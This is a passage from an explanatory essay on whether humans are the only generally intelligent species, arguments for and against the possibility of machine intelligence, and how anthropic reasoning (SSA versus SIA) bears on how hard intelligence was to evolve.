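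This method infers meaning from circumstances and does not test what a listening bonobo understands. Playback experiments are slower but test this directly. In an earlier study, chimpanzees that heard an "alarm-huu" or a "waa-bark" alone glanced over for a few seconds. When they heard the two together, some leapt into a tree, which is how apes typically react to a snake. One sceptic quoted in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* said it would challenge his view if the same analysis of bacteria found *no* nontrivial compositionality. He apparently suspects that the method would find it almost anywhere. Berthet agrees that nobody knows yet whether bonobos are special.

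Even if the result holds up, a few combinations of calls are far from a language that can express an unlimited number of thoughts. But the result does suggest that one ingredient of language is old. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* infers that the common ancestor of humans and bonobos was already combining calls extensively at least 7 million years ago. If so, humans and bonobos inherited the ability from that ancestor, and bonobos are not an independent example of it.

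The second study, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), describes five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda. The researchers hid a piece of apple in a box and gave the chimpanzees clues to where it was. According to ScienceAlert, the strong evidence was seeing the apple go into a box or seeing it through a clear side, and the weak evidence was a rattle or a few crumbs.

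The simplest experiments gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about two boxes. Chimpanzees that got the weak clue first usually switched when the strong clue pointed to the other box. When the strong clue came first, they usually kept their original choice. An animal that always followed the latest clue, or one that never reconsidered, would not have shown this pattern. According to *Study Finds Chimpanzees Revise Beliefs When Stronger Evidence Emerges*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, 20 chimpanzees took part, about 80% of their choices fitted the evidence, and roughly 18 showed the pattern individually.

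Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence explicitly. This is good evidence of flexible reasoning, but the task involved finding food, a problem that primates have always faced. The evidence for *general* intelligence would be stronger if chimpanzees could reason just as well in a domain that had never mattered to their ancestors.

### Neanderthals and other extinct humans

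The best candidates for a second case are all extinct. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago and had brains as large as those of living people. They hunted big animals, made glue from birch bark and shaped stone cores so that they could strike off flakes of a planned form. In 2016 Jacques Jaubert and colleagues described rings of broken stalagmites more than 300 metres inside Bruniquel Cave in France. They dated the rings to about 176,500 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens* is known to have lived there, and the builders must have brought light. In 2020 Bruce Hardy and colleagues reported a fragment of three-ply cord from another French site. Making such cord requires twisting fibres into strands in one direction and then twisting the strands together in the other.

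Evidence that Neanderthals used symbols is more controversial. Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues argued in 2018 that paintings in three Spanish caves are more than 64,000 years old, which would make Neanderthals the likely painters, but other specialists dispute the dates. Neanderthals left nothing like the figurative art or rapidly changing tools of later *Homo sapiens*.

This comparison is a little unfair to Neanderthals. *Homo sapiens* existed for more than 200,000 years before producing much figurative art that survives, and an archaeologist with only that part of the record would probably underestimate our species. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups, so they had fewer people to invent things and to learn from. They probably had general intelligence in the sense of learning across many unrelated domains, though nobody can test whether a Neanderthal child could have learned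 algebra.

If Neanderthals count as a case of general intelligence, Denisovans and other late humans may count as well. But these are several cases only if each species is counted separately. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* share an ancestor that lived more than half a million years ago, and they later interbred, so most people with ancestry outside Africa have around 2% Neanderthal DNA. If both species inherited general intelligence from that ancestor, it evolved once, and its presence in both is not evidence that it evolves easily.

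Brains seem to have kept growing in both lineages after they separated, so some human abilities may have evolved twice. But both lineages started from a large-brained ancestor that already made sophisticated tools. Their parallel development would therefore be evidence about the last stage in the evolution of general intelligence, but would provide little evidence about earlier stages.

Extinct relatives also show how a trait can seem rarer than it was. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler warned that many lineages may have acquired a trait before all but one died out, a point discussed in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). Barrow and Tipler thought this unlikely for traits that depend on many genes, because such traits should leave traces in a lineage's descendants. But some lineages have no descendants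 in which to find those traces. If Neanderthals had never interbred with *Homo sapiens* and had left no bones or tools, nothing in any living species would reveal that they had existed.

### An earlier industrial species

A much older civilisation would be even harder to detect. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank, one of Mills's co-authors, examined this problem in a 2018 paper. They used the name "Silurian hypothesis", after the intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*, for the idea that an industrial species lived on Earth long before humans.

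Schmidt and Frank concluded that people would be unlikely to find objects or bodies from a civilisation more than about four million years old. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, very few animals become fossils, and plate movements have destroyed nearly all the ocean floor from before the Jurassic. Chemical traces might last longer. Burning fossil fuels changes the ratio of carbon isotopes in sediments, and some plastics and other synthetic materials might survive.

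Natural events can leave similar traces. About 56 million years ago the planet warmed quickly and the carbon ratio shifted, roughly as it would after a great deal of coal was burned, but volcanic activity is a much more plausible cause. Schmidt and Frank doubted that an earlier industrial civilisation had existed.

There are other reasons to doubt that an earlier species on Earth built an industrial civilization. Humans and their relatives made stone tools, which are very durable, for about three million years before anyone built a factory. A species with a similar history would have left tools in far more sediment than its short industrial period would affect. It would probably also have mined the coal and ore near the surface, but humans found plenty of both there.

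None of this rules out a species that learned as widely as humans do but worked mostly in wood, or never took up technology. After a few million years, almost no detectable evidence of it would remain. The word "known" therefore matters more in the claim that humans are the only generally intelligent species than in the claim that they are the only industrial one.

### How the count depends on the threshold

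One could set an even lower bar than flexible learning. Kanaya and Magine (2024), in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations of General Intelligence?*, note that slime moulds can solve complex spatial problems, an ability people tend to dismiss as unrelated to human intelligence. The table starts at a somewhat higher bar and leaves out abilities produced only in a laboratory.

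| Threshold | Lineages that pass | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible learning of new tasks | Many mammals and birds, octopuses | Many fish and insects |
| Making tools | Humans and several extinct relatives, chimpanzees, orangutans, New Caledonian crows | Some other apes and birds |
| Language with unlimited sentences | *Homo sapiens* | Neanderthals and other late humans |
| Technology that improves over generations | *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals | Earlier humans, chimpanzees |
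| Science and industry | *Homo sapiens* | None known |

The humans in the table all belong to one branch, whereas crows and apes evolved tool-making independently, which is evidence about how hard that ability is to evolve. General intelligence doesn't correspond exactly to any row. Apes and crows can learn in some domains that are new to them, and Neanderthals could probably learn in many more. Only *Homo sapiens* has shown that it can learn chemistry, law and how to fly an aircraft.

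## What one case proves about possibility

One species that can learn chemistry and law is enough for an existence proof, meaning an actual case that shows a thing to be possible without showing that it is easy or likely. The existence proof for machines runs as follows:

1. A physical system, the human brain and the body that supports it, produces human intelligence.
2. Engineers could in principle reproduce what that system does in another medium, such as silicon chips.
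3. Therefore a machine with the kind of intelligence humans have is possible.

Something is possible "in principle" if no law of physics or theorem of mathematics prevents it, however long it might take. The weaker version of the second premise is that people could build some artificial device that does what the brain does. The stronger version is that an ordinary digital computer could do it with the right program. Most writers on AI mean the stronger version, and most objections are to that version.

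Dualists, who think the mind is not physical, reject the first premise. They have to explain why a stroke in one part of the brain can take away speech and why anaesthetics stop thought. A dualist can reply that the brain is like a radio, which plays badly when damaged even though the music comes from somewhere else. But then something immaterial would have to make neurons fire, and neuroscientists have found no sign of that. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that consciousness is not physical but still expects machines to match human intelligence. The first premise therefore seems safe, at least for abilities that show up in behaviour.

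### Birds and aeroplanes

In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight, writing that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but someone in 1900 could still reasonably doubt that people would ever build a flying machine.

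The comparison also shows that engineers don't have to copy nature's method. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* points out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings and use energy much less efficiently than birds. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution had to produce the same abilities with a more efficient design. The essay concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. A sceptic who points to some feature of the brain has to argue both that machines need it and that engineers won't find it soon.

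The essay's data show that the power-to-weight ratio of engines rose over time, and that powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. The essay infers that engine power determined the decade in which people first flew, while insight and experiment determined who flew first. It suggests that the size of neural networks and the length of their training may play the role for AI that engine power played for flight.

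The comparison becomes misleading here because nobody knows in advance which variable matters most. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It also suggests that the computers of 1976 might be fast enough with good enough programs.

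People also chose flight as an example after it had worked. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, lists some imitations of nature that had not worked, such as submarines that swim like fish. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself calls flight weak evidence and would like a study of other cases. Researchers also still disagree about what would count as general intelligence, whereas anyone can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground.

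Birds also gave no indication of when humans would fly. People watched them for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Theory did not help much either. According to the magazine Flying, theoretical aerodynamics existed long before aeroplanes, but nobody connected it with practical flight.

### Upper bounds on energy, size and data

The human case also gives upper bounds, since whatever humans manage with must be enough for general intelligence.

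- Energy: an adult brain uses about 20 watts. Over twenty years this comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity that a British household uses in fifteen months, and it pays for both learning and thinking. The whole body uses about 100 watts.
- Size: a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and fits in a skull.
- Data: a child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, though estimates vary several-fold.

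These figures bound what general intelligence requires in nature, but not what it requires on a silicon chip, and still less what engineers' first working design will require. However, engineers don't face the limit that the birth canal places on brain size, so a machine that fills a warehouse and uses megawatts would still count as artificial general intelligence.

The figure for data differs most from that of current AI. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times what the child hears.

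This comparison leaves out evolved structure. A child starts with a brain that natural selection has already shaped for learning, while a language model starts with random numbers in a network that engineers designed. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, slightly more than the text of 100 million words. That is a modest amount of information, but it took a very long time to evolve. Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that AI systems need some equivalent of this shaping and that it is unclear how to provide one. He concludes that machines cannot currently be intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are. Even if he is right, machines might still reach human level in some other way.

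It also leaves out everything a child learns without words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, assuming 16,000 waking hours and about one byte per second from each of two million nerve fibres. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text is about the same size. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so vision is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

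No child learns what Qwen3 learned, which includes more than a hundred languages and dialects and a good deal of programming. The gap for language alone may be much smaller. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. On its tests of grammar and comprehension, the winning design beat models trained on trillions of words.

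Learning from little data would matter most for jobs such as running a company, where nobody can collect a trillion examples. The human case shows that such learning is possible, given the right starting structure.

### Penrose and non-computable thought

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer could do everything it does. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Take any consistent formal system F that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect means "F cannot prove this sentence". G is true, but F cannot prove it. Penrose's argument, somewhat simplified, is:

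1. Suppose that a mathematician's methods of proof are equivalent to some system F.
2. She knows that her methods are sound, meaning that they prove only truths.
3. She can therefore see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G, so her methods go beyond F, which contradicts the supposition.

In a passage quoted in the essay *Paradigms for computation*, Penrose concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". Gödel's theorem still leaves two possibilities open. A mathematician's brain might carry out a sound procedure that she could never identify or prove sound, or it might carry out one that, like mathematicians themselves, is usually right and sometimes wrong.

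People face a similar limit. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made an argument like Penrose's in 1961, and C. H. Whiteley answered with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this does not show that everyone else's mind is more than a computer.

Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would disappear within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues dispute the calculation, but nobody has shown that mathematical reasoning depends on these effects. Even if it did, engineers might still build a device that used the same physics. Penrose's argument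 therefore challenges only the stronger version of the second premise, and not very convincingly.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the brain is too complex to model. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps. Engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. But the brain is a complex system, and no one can build such a model of a complex system.

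Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons for the final step of the argument. The first is that complex systems are non-ergodic, so averaging their behaviour over time and space loses information. The second is that they are non-Markovian, so what they do next depends on more than the last step or two. The second reason is weaker than it sounds. If a system's behaviour depends on its last thousand steps, no theorem prevents a modeller from including all thousand in the description of its present state, though this makes the model larger.

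Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of mathematics cannot model the brain. To prove impossibility, they would have to rule out every other kind, which they don't attempt. He adds that the complex-systems specialists they cite describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that nobody can understand them.

He also objects to the demand for emulation. Emulating a system means going through the same internal steps, while simulating it only means getting the same results. People differ in intelligence, so human level is a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either.

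The second reply seems decisive, because people are intelligent even though they cannot predict one another in detail. Similarly, engineers have been building aeroplanes for more than a century, though they still lack a complete theory of flapping wings.

### Whether learning from human data is intractable

A different objection accepts that cognition is computation and that machine intelligence is therefore possible in principle. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can achieve it in practice by training machines on human data.

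They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Her programs must fit within some fixed amount of memory. She has to find an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. Each situation is described in at most n bits, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some power of n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the algorithm A only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

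According to the theorem, this problem is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. The function 2ⁿ, for example, grows this fast. When n is 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while n³ is a million. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The task is to decide, given samples from an unknown source, whether a small, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, because one could run it on the samples and check whether the resulting program beat chance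 on new ones. Since no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, none exists for Dr. Ingenia's problem either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. The proof covers methods for Perfect-vs-Chance, which must work on samples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Dr. Ingenia needs a method to work only on samples from people, whose behaviour has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

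Guerzhoy adds that the proof, if valid, would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which restates sceptical arguments in computer science terms, also treats the proof as flawed.

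One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the unlearnable kind. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, the algorithm may become much easier to learn. A valid proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to allow for learners whose assumptions suit the data. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable.

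The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem. The objection about determinism doesn't apply here, since Dr. Ingenia's method is allowed to use chance and to fail most of the time. The objection about solving every case is essentially Guerzhoy's point.

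Children are also evidence against the strong conclusion. In under twenty years, a child learns to behave like the people around her far better than chance would allow. Evolution shaped her brain for this, but the theorem allows Dr. Ingenia any method, including one that starts with the same structure. Van Rooij and colleagues also hold that existing AI systems fail to do even slightly better than chance. This is hard to believe of language models, which predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. They are right on the more modest point that a thing can be possible without being inevitable or even practical.

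### Method, cost, date and discovery

Shulman and Bostrom note that because intelligence evolved, running an evolutionary process is one way to produce it, but not necessarily the only way or the easiest. Training neural networks, writing programs by hand or copying a brain in detail might also work. How much effort it would take to find a design is also an open question.

A design's existence also doesn't mean that people will find it. The human genome is one of about 2^6,000,000,000 possible sequences of its length, so no one could find it by trying them all. Researchers have the advantage of a working example, but studying it is slow. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later nobody could simulate everything the worm does.

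Predicting when people will build human-level AI requires still more evidence. Chalmers concludes that they will probably do so "before long", and his conclusion about timing depends on how hard it was for evolution to produce humans.

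## Why our existence says little about how hard intelligence was to evolve

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument from evolution to AI in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If it did, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines. The second line relies on the idea that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to get the same result much faster than blind evolution did.

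Chalmers mentions several ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had supernatural help, or needed a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or needed enormous luck. He clarifies the argument by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck has to deny the first one. He still finds that premise plausible.

Our existence may tell us little about how likely intelligence was to evolve, because only intelligent beings can ask the question. It is usually reasonable to dismiss extraordinary luck as an explanation. If a man says he has won the lottery five times in a row, he is probably lying. But if only five-time winners could ever talk about lotteries, every speaker would have such a story, and hearing one would tell you nothing about the odds of winning.

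### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom spell out the steps that Chalmers's second line compresses:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, the task was "non-hard" for it.
3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine that matches humans.
4. Unless such a machine is extremely difficult to build, someone will probably build one fairly soon.
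5. Therefore machines with human-level intelligence will arrive before long.

Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from problem difficulty. It leaves open which method engineers will use, whereas in a related argument they would rerun evolution on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 connects evolution with engineering and raises separate problems.

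Premise 2 is the one that luck threatens. It sounds harmless, because things that happen are usually not astronomically improbable. If a gardener plants one seed from a packet and it sprouts, she can reasonably expect a fair number of the others to sprout too. Shulman and Bostrom test the premise against two scenarios:

- Non-hard Intelligence: many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to find. A smooth path of small improvements runs from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence.
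- Hard Intelligence: workable algorithms are rare, and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes one way intelligence could be hard to evolve. In its scenario, a mind has an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity. Our ancestors had a crude substitute for the hard module that worked only in a narrow domain, until the real one appeared by luck and replaced it. Biologists would normally reject this story because complex organs evolve through many small useful changes, but under Hard Intelligence it only has to happen once, somewhere in an enormous universe.

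### What every civilisation sees

Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. Planets where intelligence did not evolve have nobody on them to observe its absence.

Our existence is weak evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers arose. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the example of a telephone poll, which cannot reveal the opinions of people who have no telephone. *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that may have led to human existence, including a moon that stabilises the Earth, a giant planet that deflects comets, an unlikely chemical accident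 that produced cells, and a long series of improbable evolutionary steps. Every intelligent species would find coincidences like these in its past, so finding them doesn't show whether intelligence is common.

Bayes' theorem makes the point exact. For two hypotheses, "easy" and "hard", and some evidence E,

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | easy) / P(E | hard).

The last term is the likelihood ratio. If E is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Walker (2017), in *Origins of Life*, applies this to the question of whether life is common, following an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. The first planet anyone could examine had to have life on it, so finding life there has a likelihood ratio of 1. Discovering a second, independent origin of life would have a ratio far above 1. A theory of how matter comes to life would also help, because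 scientists could then calculate the probability of life arising without counting cases.

Traits that observers can do without are much more informative. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrast intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. A civilisation could easily have arisen on a planet without sonar. If sonar exists on either 1% or 90% of planets with civilisations, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 90 to 1. For the same reason, the repeated evolution of clever animals such as crows and octopuses may be better evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve than the existence of humans.

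Selection effects can also support predictions. Oceans cover 71% of the Earth, and land animals like us could not have evolved on a planet with no land. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (Simpson, 2018) argues that if most habitable planets are almost entirely ocean, land-dwelling observers should expect to live on an unusually dry one that is still quite close to being covered by water. Its model predicts that oceans cover more than 90% of most habitable planets, which astronomers may one day be able to check.

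Some people dispute that the likelihood ratio for our own existence is 1. The ratio is 1 if the evidence is "some observers exist somewhere" and the universe is large enough to make that nearly certain, but it might not be if the evidence is "I exist".

### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main positions with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the rules, but nobody can see into the other rooms. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is between 1 and 10. What should you believe about the coin before and after you learn this?

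The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under SSA, you start with ordinary probabilities for what the world is like and then update on your own position in it (Haggstrom 2022, *Another presumptuous philosopher*).

Before you learn your room number, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, because everybody in either world is in your situation. After you learn it, heads becomes much more likely. If the coin landed heads, 100% of people are in rooms 1 to 10, while if it landed tails only 1% are. The probability of heads is therefore

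(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. To apply it, you multiply the ordinary probability of each world by the number of people in it whose situation you couldn't tell apart from your own, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Before you learn your room number, 1,000 such people exist under tails and 10 under heads, so tails is 100 times as likely. Afterwards there are 10 either way, so heads and tails are equally likely.

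| Rule | Probability of heads before you learn the number | Probability of heads after |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, learning your room number shifts the odds by a factor of 100 towards heads. The rules disagree only about what the odds should be before you learn it, and so about whether your existence alone is evidence for tails.

The argument for SSA is that the coin is fair and somebody was going to wake up in a room however it landed. Shulman argues for SIA by describing a radio show that calls one random telephone number if a coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your telephone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) applies similar reasoning to existence, arguing that a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person. A defender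 of SSA can reply that you already existed before the radio show called and might not have been picked, whereas nobody exists to be picked before they are created. Much of the dispute depends on whether this difference matters.

### Easy or hard evolution in numbers

Suppose a billion planets have life, and you think two hypotheses are equally likely. Under "easy", each planet has a 1 in 10 chance of producing intelligence. Under "hard", the chance is 1 in a million. You would expect 100 million civilisations under "easy" and 1,000 under "hard".

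Under SSA, with all evolved civilisations as the reference class, every member of the class would find that evolution had produced it, whichever hypothesis is true. Both hypotheses also make it practically certain that at least one civilisation exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay even.

Under SIA, you compare the numbers of observers. If all civilisations are about the same size and otherwise like ours, "easy" has 100,000,000 / 1,000 = 100,000 times as many. You should therefore favour "easy" by 100,000 to 1, even without any fossil evidence.

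If the universe instead had only 100 planets, you would expect about ten civilisations on "easy", and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. On "hard", that chance would be only about 1 in 10,000, so there would probably be no observers. The existence of observers would therefore favour "easy" by about 10,000 to 1, even under SSA.

In general, if each of N planets independently has a chance p of producing intelligence, the likelihood under SSA is the chance of at least one success:

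1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Under SIA, it is proportional to the expected number of successes, N × p. The table applies both rules to universes of different sizes.

| Planets with life | Chance of at least one civilisation on "easy" | Chance of at least one on "hard" | Odds for "easy" under SSA | Odds for "easy" under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 100,000 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.01% | 10,000 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
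| 1 million | about 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 1 billion | about 100% | about 100% | 1 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |

If there is only one planet, SSA and SIA support "easy" equally, because intelligence evolving there would be surprising if "hard" were true, and observers could not have come from anywhere else. As the number of planets grows, SSA supports "easy" less and less, while the support from SIA stays the same.

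The selection effect therefore hides the difficulty of evolving intelligence only if the universe is big enough that intelligence would probably evolve somewhere despite that difficulty. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains up to about 10²⁴ stars. If each had a planet with life, the chance that any of those planets produced a civilisation would be about 1 in 10⁹⁷⁶ under Hard Intelligence. Someone who thought that nothing existed beyond the observable universe could therefore reject Hard Intelligence, even under SSA, but few cosmologists think that. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, note that cosmologists agree that the cosmos is enormous, and that most of them probably think it is infinite.

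### Objections to SIA

In Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, SIA initially makes Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. They point out that no realistic evidence could overcome this. Even if everything biologists knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false. SIA therefore settles a question about the history of life with almost no need for biological evidence.

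Bostrom and Ćirković object to SIA with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In the version closest to the question about evolution, physicists have two equally plausible theories. Both describe a cosmos of the same vast size, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers in each region of space. The physicists are about to run a simple test when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the crowded universe by a trillion to one. They bet with him and run the test, which favours the sparse universe. The chance that the result is misleading is one in a million, so it only reduces the philosopher's odds for the crowded universe to about a million to one. He accepts a second bet on a repeat of the experiment, and Bostrom and Ćirković think he is making a fool of himself.

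Neal thinks the philosopher's reasoning is correct in this version. He separates theories that differ in the density of observers from theories that differ in the size of the universe, and holds that the thought experiment supports no clear conclusion about size. The theories that intelligence evolves easily and that it rarely evolves differ in density, since the planets are the same and only the share with civilisations changes. Neal and Bostrom therefore disagree about the kind of case that matters here.

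The blog post *Suspicious arguments regarding cow counting* answers the complaint that SIA favours larger populations whatever the evidence. If people's usual reasoning were biased towards small worlds, any correct method would have to favour larger ones every time by comparison. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the usual reasoning is biased.

SIA also makes you certain that you live in a universe with infinitely many observers like you if you give such a universe any probability above zero. If the universe is infinite whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, there are infinitely many observers on both hypotheses, and the ratio between them is undefined. Shulman and Bostrom note that both SSA and SIA need an additional rule for weighting observers in such universes.

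SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence either, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. We live on an old planet and see no sign of other civilisations in our galaxy. If intelligence evolved quickly and everywhere, most civilisations would be on younger planets or have visible neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom say this might seem to favour an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence taking several billion years to evolve and arising fairly reliably.

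The sky could also be empty because travel between stars is practically impossible, or because civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first. SIA favours such explanations because they allow many civilisations like ours to exist without meeting. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, that advanced AI should be good at overcoming obstacles to space travel, so the lack of visitors is some evidence that nobody builds it. They doubt how much this matters, because SIA also makes it more likely that we are living in a computer simulation, in which case the sky we see may not show what the universe is really like.

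### Objections to SSA

SSA requires a reference class, and the choice can decide the answer. Suppose the class includes every conscious animal, not only members of civilisations. Assume for simplicity that all planets with life have the same number of conscious animals, and that the same share of those animals have human-level intelligence wherever it evolves. A random member of the class is then 100,000 times more likely to have human-level intelligence if "easy" is true than if "hard" is true. So SSA now favours "easy" by 100,000 to 1, even in a universe of a billion planets. In Shulman's terms, the choice is between treating Earth as a typical planet and treating it as a typical planet with a civilisation.

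Most people would leave chimpanzees and mice out of the reference class, since they can't ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. But a narrow class can also keep evidence from changing your beliefs. In God's Coin Toss, if your reference class contains only people who know they are in rooms 1 to 10, learning your number doesn't change the odds of heads under SSA. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing prior probabilities, which many statisticians accept. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express a belief about the world, so it shouldn't affect what anyone believes about the facts.

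SIA largely avoids this problem. Let C be the number of observers in your reference class in some world, and D the number with exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the world's probability by C, and SSA then multiplies it by D/C, the chance that a random member of the class has your evidence. The product is D, so the size of the class doesn't matter as long as the class includes everyone who might have your evidence.

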